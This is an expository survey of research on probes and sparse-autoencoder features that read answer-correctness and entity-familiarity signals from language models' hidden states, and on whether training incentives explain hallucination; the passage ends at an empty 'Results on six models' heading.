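# Hidden-state signals of answer correctness in reasoning models

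## Hidden states, probes and the argument from ignored knowledge

Large language models sometimes make false statements in fluent, confident prose, an error called hallucination. A small classifier that reads a model's internal activations can often detect a wrong answer even when the text shows no doubt. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used such a classifier to choose among thirty attempts at the same question. It often picked the right answer to questions that the model usually got wrong.

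Observations like this support what one may call the argument from ignored knowledge. On this argument, the model has information that its answer is unreliable but answers anyway, because training and grading reward lucky guesses and give no credit for "I don't know". If that is right, developers could reduce hallucination by changing what they reward, without giving models any new ability to monitor themselves. The argument applies most directly to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer and which developers commonly train with rewards for correct final answers.

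"Knowledge" here can mean either that the model contains the right answer while giving a wrong one, or that it contains a signal that its answer is unreliable. Such a signal is enough for abstention (declining to answer), even when the model doesn't contain the right answer.

### Reading a model's hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called a hidden state. Mistral-7b, one of the models Orgad and colleagues tested, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token answer produces 640 hidden states. The model uses the final layer's hidden state to compute the probabilities for the next token, and the user sees only the chosen token.

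A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from hidden states. For a hidden state *h* it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where *w* is a vector of weights, one per entry of *h*, and *b* is a constant. The result *p* lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability that the answer is right. To train the probe, researchers put questions with known answers to the model, compare each response with the reference, and label it *z* = 1 if right and *z* = 0 if wrong. They save the hidden state at one layer and one token of each response. Then they adjust *w* and *b* to make the average of −[*z* log *p* + (1 − *z*) log(1 − *p*)] as small as possible, which pushes *p* up on right answers and down on wrong ones. The language model itself does not change.

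A probe has to be tested on questions that were not used to fit it. With 4,096 adjustable weights, it can fit chance patterns in a small training set. If a researcher tries every layer and reports the best one, that layer may also have scored well partly by chance. Orgad and colleagues therefore chose the layer on a separate validation set. When a probe passes such a test, the hidden states carry a correctness signal, which is information that predicts whether the model's answer is or will be right.

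The usual metric for a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a probe scores three correct answers at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers at 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, all but the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6 are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

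Only the order of the scores enters into this. Divide all five by ten and the AUROC stays at 0.83, although the probe now gives its best answer a 9% chance of being right. Whether the numbers themselves are trustworthy is a matter of calibration, the match between confidence and the actual rate of being right. Its standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compute by sorting *n* answers into ten bins by confidence:

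$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. If ten answers have 90% confidence and six are right, while ten others have 50% confidence and five are right, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15.

Confidence can be badly calibrated and still informative. Zeng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B, a model without reasoning training, state its confidence on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It solved under 10% of them, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.752, which implies an average of about 85% if it was overconfident throughout. The AUROC was still 0.695, because the model tended to state somewhat lower confidence when it was wrong.

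A probe finds only the property its labels mark, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct each hidden state closely as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large fixed set. Each direction is a feature, and researchers interpret it after training by looking at the texts on which its coefficient is large.

Researchers can also take a direction found by a probe or an autoencoder and try steering, which means adding the direction to the hidden states during generation, or removing it, to see whether behaviour changes. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collects experiments in which single directions controlled reflection. Steering provides causal evidence that a probe cannot, but a strong intervention can change the output even if the model hardly uses that direction when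 left alone.

### Two ways to make a reasoning model

Developers take a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text, and train it further in a stage called post-training. The distinctive method for reasoning models is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, and a program sets the reward by checking the final answer against a reference or running the model's code against tests. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one problem, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. In the simplest version of RLVR, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer.

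Distillation takes another route. A distilled model learns by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model and has no reinforcement learning of its own. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, came from fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, 600,000 of them long reasoning chains, that an intermediate version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had produced. DeepCoder-14B-Preview then took this distilled model and added reinforcement learning on programming problems. Zeng and colleagues compared the two with an instruction-tuned model of the same family for just this reason, to separate the effect of imitation from the effect of reward. (They also found that reasoning models declined far fewer factual questions.)

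Distilled models and models trained with a reward are easy to confuse, because both write the same sort of "wait, let me check" prose. But no reward acted on the weights of a purely distilled model, so an experiment on one cannot show what a reward does to a correctness signal. The two kinds of training also seem to change a model's internals differently. Hu and colleagues cite circuit analyses, which trace the components behind a behaviour. In these analyses, imitation activated many new attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens), while GRPO activated far fewer.

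### The incentive account

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of the view that models hallucinate because training and grading reward guessing over abstention. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They compare the model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank.

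The arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the chance that a guess is right. Under right-or-wrong grading the guess earns *p* on average and abstention earns 0, so a guess with a 20% chance is worth 0.2 and beats silence. Now let each error cost *L* points. The guess earns

$$p - (1 - p)L$$

which is above zero only when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, the guess with a 20% chance earns 0.2 − 2.4 = −2.2, and answering pays only above 75% confidence. In the other direction, a grader who wants answers only above confidence *t* should charge *t*/(1 − *t*) per error. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, a slip; its own formula gives 3.) GRPO scores each answer against its group instead of against zero, so its threshold needs a derivation of its own.

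Kalai and colleagues prove a general form of the first half, showing that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the other, WildBench, gives partial credit at most. Since developers use such scores to choose models, data and methods, their choices push models to guess even if no one intends it. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Vempala says that post-training itself creates this pressure, because it penalises "I don't know" as much as an error, and that this damages calibration. RLVR with a 0-or-1 reward penalises them equally, since both receive 0.

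*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, adds an experiment on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It tested four reasoning models that were then at the frontier: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a simple remedy, each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while the published scores imply that its errors fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%. GPT-5 would therefore score lower with the remedy on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, despite making fewer errors.

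The experimenters also told the models, with each question, how much credit an abstention would earn. The amounts were equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. The models may lack a good internal estimate of their own reliability, or they may have one but not use it when the prompt states the stakes. The success of the two-answer remedy favours the second explanation, because it separated good answers from bad without adding any facts. However, the remedy used an extra sample and an extra judgement, and the hidden states of a single answer may not contain the information these provided.

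Missing knowledge has its own place in the incentive account, and the argument from ignored knowledge tends to skip it. Kalai and colleagues treat pretraining as a separate source of error. A model that generates text is implicitly also a classifier of text: call a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's error rate is at least

$$2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

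where err<sub>iiv</sub> is the error rate of that "is it valid?" classifier, |*V*| and |*E*| count the valid and the erroneous statements, and δ is a miscalibration term that pretraining keeps small. For birthdays each person has 364 wrong dates, so the middle term is small too, and a fact that no pattern predicts becomes an error that no pretraining avoids. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions.

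On this account, rewards explain why a model gives a date when it could have declined to answer, but not why it lacks the correct date. Kalai and colleagues' result holds for any beliefs the model has, however inaccurate, so it does not assume that the model can tell which of its dates are wrong. The argument from ignored knowledge adds that assumption, which needs separate evidence.

There are also rival explanations of why models guess. Alongside the incentive account, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that every computable model hallucinates on some inputs, and the tendency of human raters to prefer responses that agree with them. Hu and colleagues report a further mechanism specific to reasoning RL, in which giving a reward only at the final answer makes updates noisy and keeps the model's predictions scattered, which can lead it to wrong answers.

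### Where the idea of hidden self-knowledge came from

The early evidence was behavioural. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed a model its own proposed answer and asked for the probability that it was true. Larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell instead used a classifier that read the model's activations in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). Orgad and colleagues list this study among those whose probes were applied to text the model had not generated itself, and a signal that a given sentence is true differs from a signal that the model's own answer is wrong. In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024), Duan, Yang and Tam found that the hidden states of LLaMA-family models differed between genuine and fabricated answers.

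Orgad and colleagues combined these lines of work in October 2024. They had four models (Mistral-7b, Llama3-8b and the instruction-tuned version of each) write free-form answers to questions from ten datasets, dropped the refusals, and trained probes at many layers and tokens. None of the four was a reasoning model. Their main finding was that the signal is strongest at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUROC for Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions (TriviaQA), sentences where the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to (Winobias), and mathematics problems.

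| Method | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The second and last rows show the puzzle. When asked directly, the model did no better than chance on two of the three tasks, but a linear readout of its activations separated right answers from wrong ones very well. The gap is smaller for other models. For Llama3-8b-instruct on mathematics, the lowest token score reached 0.89, compared with 0.95 for the probe.

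In the third row, the probe scored 0.82 on Winobias at the end of the question, before the model had produced any of its answer. Much of what the probe detects may therefore be how hard the question is for this model.

Orgad and colleagues sampled thirty answers to each question at random and used the probe to pick the one it scored highest. Accuracy rose on all three tasks they tried, by as much as 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, namely those where the model was mostly wrong, wavered between two answers, or scattered over many. This is the best early evidence that a model can hold a correct answer in some usable form and still fail to give it. Two of their other findings weaken that evidence. Probes trained on one dataset rarely outperformed simple token scores on a different kind of task, so there seems to be no single "truth" direction. The argument's appeal also comes from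 stubborn, confident errors, and these were among the hardest to recognise when Orgad and colleagues trained probes to identify types of error. Where the model gave the same wrong answer in at least half of its attempts, the probes' AUROC was 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for scattered guessing.

### Five conditions for the argument

To get from a probe's score to a conclusion about rewards, the argument needs five things to hold of the same model.

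1. A probe can decode the signal. It must predict correctness on new questions, and it should beat cheap alternatives such as token probabilities.
2. The signal concerns the model's own answer, and not only the question's difficulty or wording. A probe that has learned "long questions about obscure people tend to go wrong" would do well on a mixed test set without reading anything about the answer. A sharper test takes several answers to one question and asks whether the probe ranks the right ones above the wrong ones.
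3. The model's own computation could use it. The signal has to arise early enough, and in a form that later layers or later tokens can read. At the answer token the answer is already on the page, so a model that replies in one short sentence has little chance to act, while a model with pages of reasoning ahead of it can turn back.
4. The signal survives reasoning RL. There are two ways to check. A frozen probe, fitted before the training and applied unchanged afterwards, shows whether the signal still lies in the same direction. A refit probe, trained anew on the later model, shows whether the information is there at all. If the frozen probe fails and the refit probe succeeds, the signal has moved.
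5. Changing only the reward makes the model act on it. This calls for two training runs with the same starting model, problems and algorithm, where one pays for abstention or charges for errors and the other does not. The abstentions must then fall on the answers that the signal marks as bad.

The first condition is not enough to establish the incentive account, even when a model has a signal and does not act on it. In a made-up example, two models each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly. One has no signal of which 40 it gets right. The other has a signal that picks out 30 questions, of which it answers 27 correctly, and its other 13 correct answers are scattered among the remaining 70. Under right-or-wrong grading, both get their best score, 40, by answering everything, so they behave identically and have the same incentive to guess. If each error instead loses 3 points, the model without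 a signal would score 40 − 180 = −140 by answering everything, and does best to decline all 100 questions. The model with the signal does best to answer only the 30 questions it picks out, scoring 27 − 9 = 18. We can tell the two models apart only by changing the reward and checking which questions each declines. Counting abstentions would not be enough, because the model without a signal abstains more.

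Even a model with the signal might fail to behave like the second one. A probe is trained on many answers labeled right or wrong. The model has no such labels when it answers, and its later layers may not read the direction that the probe found. The fault would then lie in the readout, the computation that turns what a model represents into what it says. A new reward might still fix the problem, but by building a new readout, which is closer to teaching an ability than to supplying an incentive. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the signal both before and after the new training. If the probe's AUROC was already high and hardly changes while the model's abstentions come to match the signal, the reward has put existing information to use. If the AUROC rises during training, the model has learned something about itself.

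The early results also fit an explanation that doesn't involve rewards for guessing. Two of the four models that Orgad and colleagues studied, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, were pretrained models that had not yet been trained with rewards, and probes recognised types of error in them about as well as in the two instruction-tuned models. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the tendency to produce likely text may override whatever favours true text. If so, the gap between what a model encodes and what it outputs exists before any reward for guessing is applied, and is already present when reasoning RL begins.

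## Signals of known and unknown names before an answer begins

A model that gives short answers needs a signal that it may not know the answer before it starts replying, so that it can decline in time. When a question is about a person, film or place, one early position to check for this signal is the end of the name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked there for sparse autoencoder features that separate names the model can recall facts about from names it can't.

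### Finding the features

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, an open database of facts. They had two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, fill in attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that the labels are rough, because a model can guess an attribute without having learned anything about the entity, or get the few tested attributes wrong despite having learned others.

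They then ran the models on prompts containing these names and recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. The features came from Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders that Google had trained on the base models, meaning the pretrained versions without chat training. Each feature got a separation score,

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

where *f* is the share of known or unknown names on which the feature is active. The score for detecting unknown names is the same difference with the sign reversed. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would have a score of 0.85. Ferrando and colleagues computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, took the lowest of the four, and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. This favours features that work for names of any kind. They also threw out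 features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text.

The best features were active almost only on one class. In the smaller model, the scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". In a further test on 283 song titles from after the models' training cutoff, the unknown-entity features were active more often and the known-entity features less often.

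If we use only whether a feature is active, its AUROC is (1 + *s*)/2, so the made-up score of 0.85 corresponds to about 0.93. But this figure would overstate how well the feature detects errors, because the test leaves out half-known entities, which are the hard cases, and its labels describe entities rather than particular answers. When the name comes first in the prompt, the hidden state at its last token can't depend on which fact the prompt will ask for.

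Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that separate right from wrong answers in a chat model, Gemma 2B, at a token just before the answer. They excluded questions the model declined to answer. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.732, close to the 0.76 that Orgad and colleagues' probe reached at the end of trivia questions. In ordinary text, this feature is active on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation.

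### What steering did to refusals and inventions

The chat version of Gemma 2 sometimes declines questions about unknown entities, typically saying it has no access to the information. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the entity features control these refusals by asking the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. They added a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden states at the end of the name and at the template tokens after it.

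Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to almost 100% for every type of entity, and it could make the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts. For example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, while the steered model made up a fact about him. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern with weaker effects.

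These interventions were large, about twice the length of the hidden state, and they gave only rough control over the model's answers. For example, when asked where a player named Leo Barnhorst was born, the model answered Berlin without steering. It declined to answer at strengths from 200 to 400, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player.

A second experiment by Ferrando and colleagues gives better evidence about how the unmodified model works. They edited every weight matrix that writes to the hidden states so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. Because the edit added nothing to the hidden states, the unmodified model must have been using that direction, or something closely tied to it, to refuse.

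The features also affect recall. In Gemma, early attention heads gather information from a name's tokens into its last token, and later heads carry attributes from there to the point where the answer begins. The later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to the name, even for known entities. Steering may therefore have produced some refusals by disrupting the model's recall of the fact, and not only by making it more cautious.

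Google had trained the autoencoders on the base model, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat model. Pretraining had therefore produced the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names before any training to refuse. Google's fine-tuning data for Gemma 2 then included examples that encourage refusals, and chat training seems to have attached this behaviour to the existing features. The argument from ignored knowledge requires this sequence. However, this training used examples of refusals, and the experiment did not compare two rewards. The signal also remained poorly connected to the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, the chat model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed this only a little.

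### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement for part of the network, built from 30 million sparse features, and used it to graph, for each prompt, which features raise or lower others. They tested the graphs by changing those features in the original model. They say the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the cases below are selected successes.

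One prompt concerned Michael Batkin, a made-up or at least obscure person. Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, Haiku responded with an apology and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him.

In the second case, features related to sports made the model more likely to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features got direct input from features that are active in any exchange between a user and the assistant, so refusal appears to be the default. A group of "unfamiliar name" features, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, made refusal more likely still.

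When the model is asked about Michael Jordan's sport, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, which is active by default, and the model outputs "Basketball".

The interventions mostly fit this account. Turning up the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Turning them down on the Jordan question sometimes led to words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

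They also explain the origin of guessing differently from the incentive account. They consider hallucination the natural behaviour of a pretrained model, which assistant fine-tuning reduces. Haiku's circuit shows that post-training can create a tendency to decline. Training only on right-or-wrong answers might weaken this tendency, but a model can also hallucinate while the tendency is intact.

### A familiar name without the fact

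Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who coauthored the study, it replied that it could not confidently name one.

On the Batson question, none of the known-answer features the researchers had identified was active, and the "can't answer" features produced the refusal. On the Karpathy question, several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the refusal. Turning these features down far enough made the "can't answer" features more active, and Haiku declined to answer.

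The part of the model that decides whether to decline received a false "known" signal, because the circuit treated familiarity with the name as a sign that the model had the fact. Given that signal, answering was the appropriate response, even for a model whose training had penalised errors. This was therefore an error of self-knowledge. The argument from ignored knowledge would attribute it to the model overriding a warning because guessing is rewarded, but Haiku had no suppressed warning in this circuit.

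Features that the method missed might have signaled a likely error. The weaker activation for Karpathy also provides some information, and a harsher penalty for errors could train a model to answer only when the signal is stronger. But a higher threshold would also make it withhold correct answers about moderately famous people. To avoid that trade-off, the model needs a signal about the particular fact.

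Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, report linear features that indicate whether a model will recall the right attribute for a given entity and relation. Entity features don't encode the relation, so they can't distinguish between knowing which field someone works in and knowing what that person has published. The signal was robust to small changes in formatting, emerged rapidly during training, and peaked in the intermediate layers. Even so, it may track successful retrieval more than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge. If so, a false answer that a model retrieves fluently could produce internal states much like those of a true one.

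### Predicting accuracy from the question alone

Entity features need a name, but a probe at the end of the question can be tried on any subject. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained such probes on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state *h* at the question's last token, let the model answer, and averaged the hidden states separately for questions it went on to get right (μ<sub>true</sub>) and wrong (μ<sub>false</sub>). The probe's direction is the difference of the two averages, and its score is the position of a new question along it:

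$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\|w\|}$$

Here μ is the midpoint between the averages. A probe this simple has little capacity to fit chance patterns, and 160 questions were enough for it to work well.

They trained the direction on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and applied it unchanged to other datasets. For comparison, they trained a text-only predictor on the same right-or-wrong labels, using question embeddings from a separate OpenAI model instead of the tested model's hidden states. The table gives AUROC for two of the six models.

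| Test questions | Llama 3.3 70B, probe | Llama 3.3 70B, text only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, probe | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.735 | 0.790 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.825 | 0.709 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.879 | 0.663 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.638 | 0.601 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.847 | 0.337 |
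| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.552 | 0.576 |

On trivia, the text-only predictor beat the probe for five of the six models, so a good part of what a question-only probe detects there is visible in the question's wording and need not involve self-monitoring. On cities and birth years, the probe did clearly better for all six models, so it had captured something about the particular model that carried over to new kinds of factual question. The models' stated confidence was usually much less informative, although Llama 3.3 70B's reached an AUROC of 0.913 on arithmetic, higher than the probe's.

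Some models answered "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt pressed them for an answer. These questions lay at the far low end of the direction, below those that the models attempted and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had counted "I don't know" replies as wrong answers during training, which partly explains the low scores, but not why they were lower than those of other wrong answers. This gap suggests that models decline to answer when the signal is very low, and guess over a wide range above that.

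The most extreme errors resemble the Karpathy case. When Mistral 7B answered that A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, was born in 1892 instead of 1882, its probe gave the answer one of the highest scores among wrong birth years. The correct answers with the highest scores were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A direction that tracks how well a model knows a person would produce both results, and would also explain why training on trivia helped with cities and birth years.

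The probe trained on TriviaQA did not transfer to the math word problems in GSM8K. Its AUROC there was between 0.499 and 0.601 across the six models, close to guessing, and training on more TriviaQA questions did not help. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret this to mean that factual recall and arithmetic reasoning rely on different internal checks. Probes trained on each dataset did reasonably well on held-out questions from the same dataset, so the hidden states contain some information about success in mathematics, but not along the direction learned from trivia questions.

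The result provides little evidence about reasoning models while they are reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a distilled model, and it received the same prompts as the others, with no special provision for reasoning. The six models solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the GSM8K problems. When a model writes several pages before answering, its success also depends on steps it hasn't yet produced when the question ends, so a probe has to be applied along the reasoning trace to capture them.

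### Do models act on the signal?

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether commercial models act on their own confidence when doing so can raise the score. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. The model is instructed to maximise the number of questions the team gets right, and it can judge the teammate's ability from a record of earlier questions in the prompt. Passing can therefore earn credit, unlike answering "I don't know" on an ordinary benchmark.

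The game used scientific reasoning questions and obscure factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Ackerman had already tested every model on the same questions without the option to delegate. Ackerman then measured how strongly getting a question right in that first test correlated with choosing to answer it in the game, after controlling for the question's topic, length and other surface cues. A model that chose to answer exactly the questions it could get right would score close to 1. The highest score across the four question sets and 17 models, released up to August 2025, was 0.3, though many scores were significantly above zero and newer models tended to do better.

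Some of the shortfall comes from the measure, because a model can be confident but wrong. Ackerman therefore also used the spread of the model's probabilities over the answer options in the first test, which reflects its uncertainty whether or not its answer was right. With this measure, the best correlation was close to 0.5. So the models used some internal confidence, but a large part of their choices had other causes. Surface cues often predicted the choices as well as confidence did, and nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they answered those questions more accurately than average.

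Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player scored alone, by 5.4 points on the multiple-choice reasoning questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models in particular tended to answer themselves. Ackerman suggests that post-training instilled this habit. That would fit the incentive account, since a habit of answering could persist after the rewards that formed it are gone. The misleading cues fit that account less well, because the game gave models a reason to act on their confidence, which is all the account says they lack.

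Two Gemini models played both with and without a reasoning stage, and seemed to do worse with it. But after reasoning, they put nearly all their probability on one option, so there was little variation in their uncertainty with which to find a correlation.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training could also damage what these signals depend on. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven mixtures of question-answer pairs, in which the share of facts unknown to the model ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained the models to imitate the given answers, without reinforcement learning or examples of abstention. Training on more unknown facts led to more errors on other questions, and longer training made the effect worse. Llama 3.1 8B answered 33.3% of the development questions correctly after training on known facts alone, but 17.8% after long training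 on unknown facts alone.

The researchers looked for sparse autoencoder features whose activity rose or fell steadily with the share of unfamiliar facts, then steered the damaged models with one feature at a time. The best feature for Llama raised accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%. Across the three models, 72% to 87% of the facts recovered by the top features were ones that the model trained on known facts also got right. Much of the lost knowledge was therefore still in the weights, but the training had disrupted access to it. The models' earlier wrong answers on these facts did not come from a reward for guessing.

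Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts changes features involved in recall, but *MoRFI* leaves open whether it changes the known- and unknown-entity features. The paper's method selects features by their trend across the mixtures, and two of the strongest in Llama respond to places and countries.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, report results closer to Ferrando and colleagues' mechanism. They invented 3,000 people, taught a small Qwen model about 2,000 of them, and fine-tuned it on sets that included facts about the others. When all the fine-tuning facts of one type, such as birth years, were new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The model also paid less attention to the person's name when it began its answer. A training penalty that kept attention outputs near their earlier state reduced the damage.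 Training on a small batch of known facts at the end also reduced it, and restored attention to the names.

In Gemma, the unknown-entity feature also reduces attention to names. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts might therefore make that feature activate on people the model knows, but this is a guess because Dang and colleagues measured attention, not features.

Less is known about reasoning models. A literature search found no study of known- and unknown-entity features in a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason, though one may exist. The closest case is the Qwen model in *No Answer Needed*, but that model was distilled. Zeng and colleagues found that reasoning models decline far fewer factual questions. This could be because the unknown-entity features have become less active. The features may also be as active as before but no longer lead to a refusal, and only in that case would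 the models be failing to use information they have.

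## Intermediate answers in long mathematical reasoning

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, writes "wait", and works through the problem again before giving a final answer. Researchers can look for a correctness signal at each intermediate answer, while the model can still revise it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes at these points and used them to decide when a model could stop. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is right but fail to use this information, which is close to the argument from ignored knowledge.

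### From a trace to labelled answers

Zhang and colleagues gave each model up to 1,000 training problems from each of four datasets: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), AIME (past exams) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles). They split each reasoning trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk at every paragraph containing one of seven expressions, such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check", which they treated as the start of a new line of reasoning.

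Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted any answer in each chunk and marked it right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. The researchers merged chunks without an answer into the closest chunk that had one. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's solutions to 1,000 MATH problems yielded 6,259 chunks, 77% of which had a right answer.

The probe read the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each chunk. It could be linear or have a small intermediate layer, and a search over settings chose the linear form for 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in many of these datasets, so a probe could get a low loss by calling nearly everything right. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues weighted the loss:

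$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\bigl[\,w\alpha\, z_i \log p_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\bigr]$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is again the right-or-wrong label, *w* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, and α is an adjustable factor. With 77% of answers right, *w* is 0.30, and α = 1 would give the two classes equal total weight. The search selected α = 2 for this model on MATH, so each right answer counted 0.6 times as much as a wrong one.

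The interpretation of a probe's good score depends on where in the chunk the hidden state is read. A chunk continues past its answer until the next "wait", so by the last token the model may already have commented on the result. The model also uses the last layer to choose its next word, which at the end of a chunk often begins another check. The probe may therefore partly detect that the model is ready to conclude. *DyCon* (2026) reports a related failure in a small network that read hidden states to predict when a model first reached the right answer. The network scored well, but it had often learned to detect phrases such as "In conclusion" instead.

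### Results on six models

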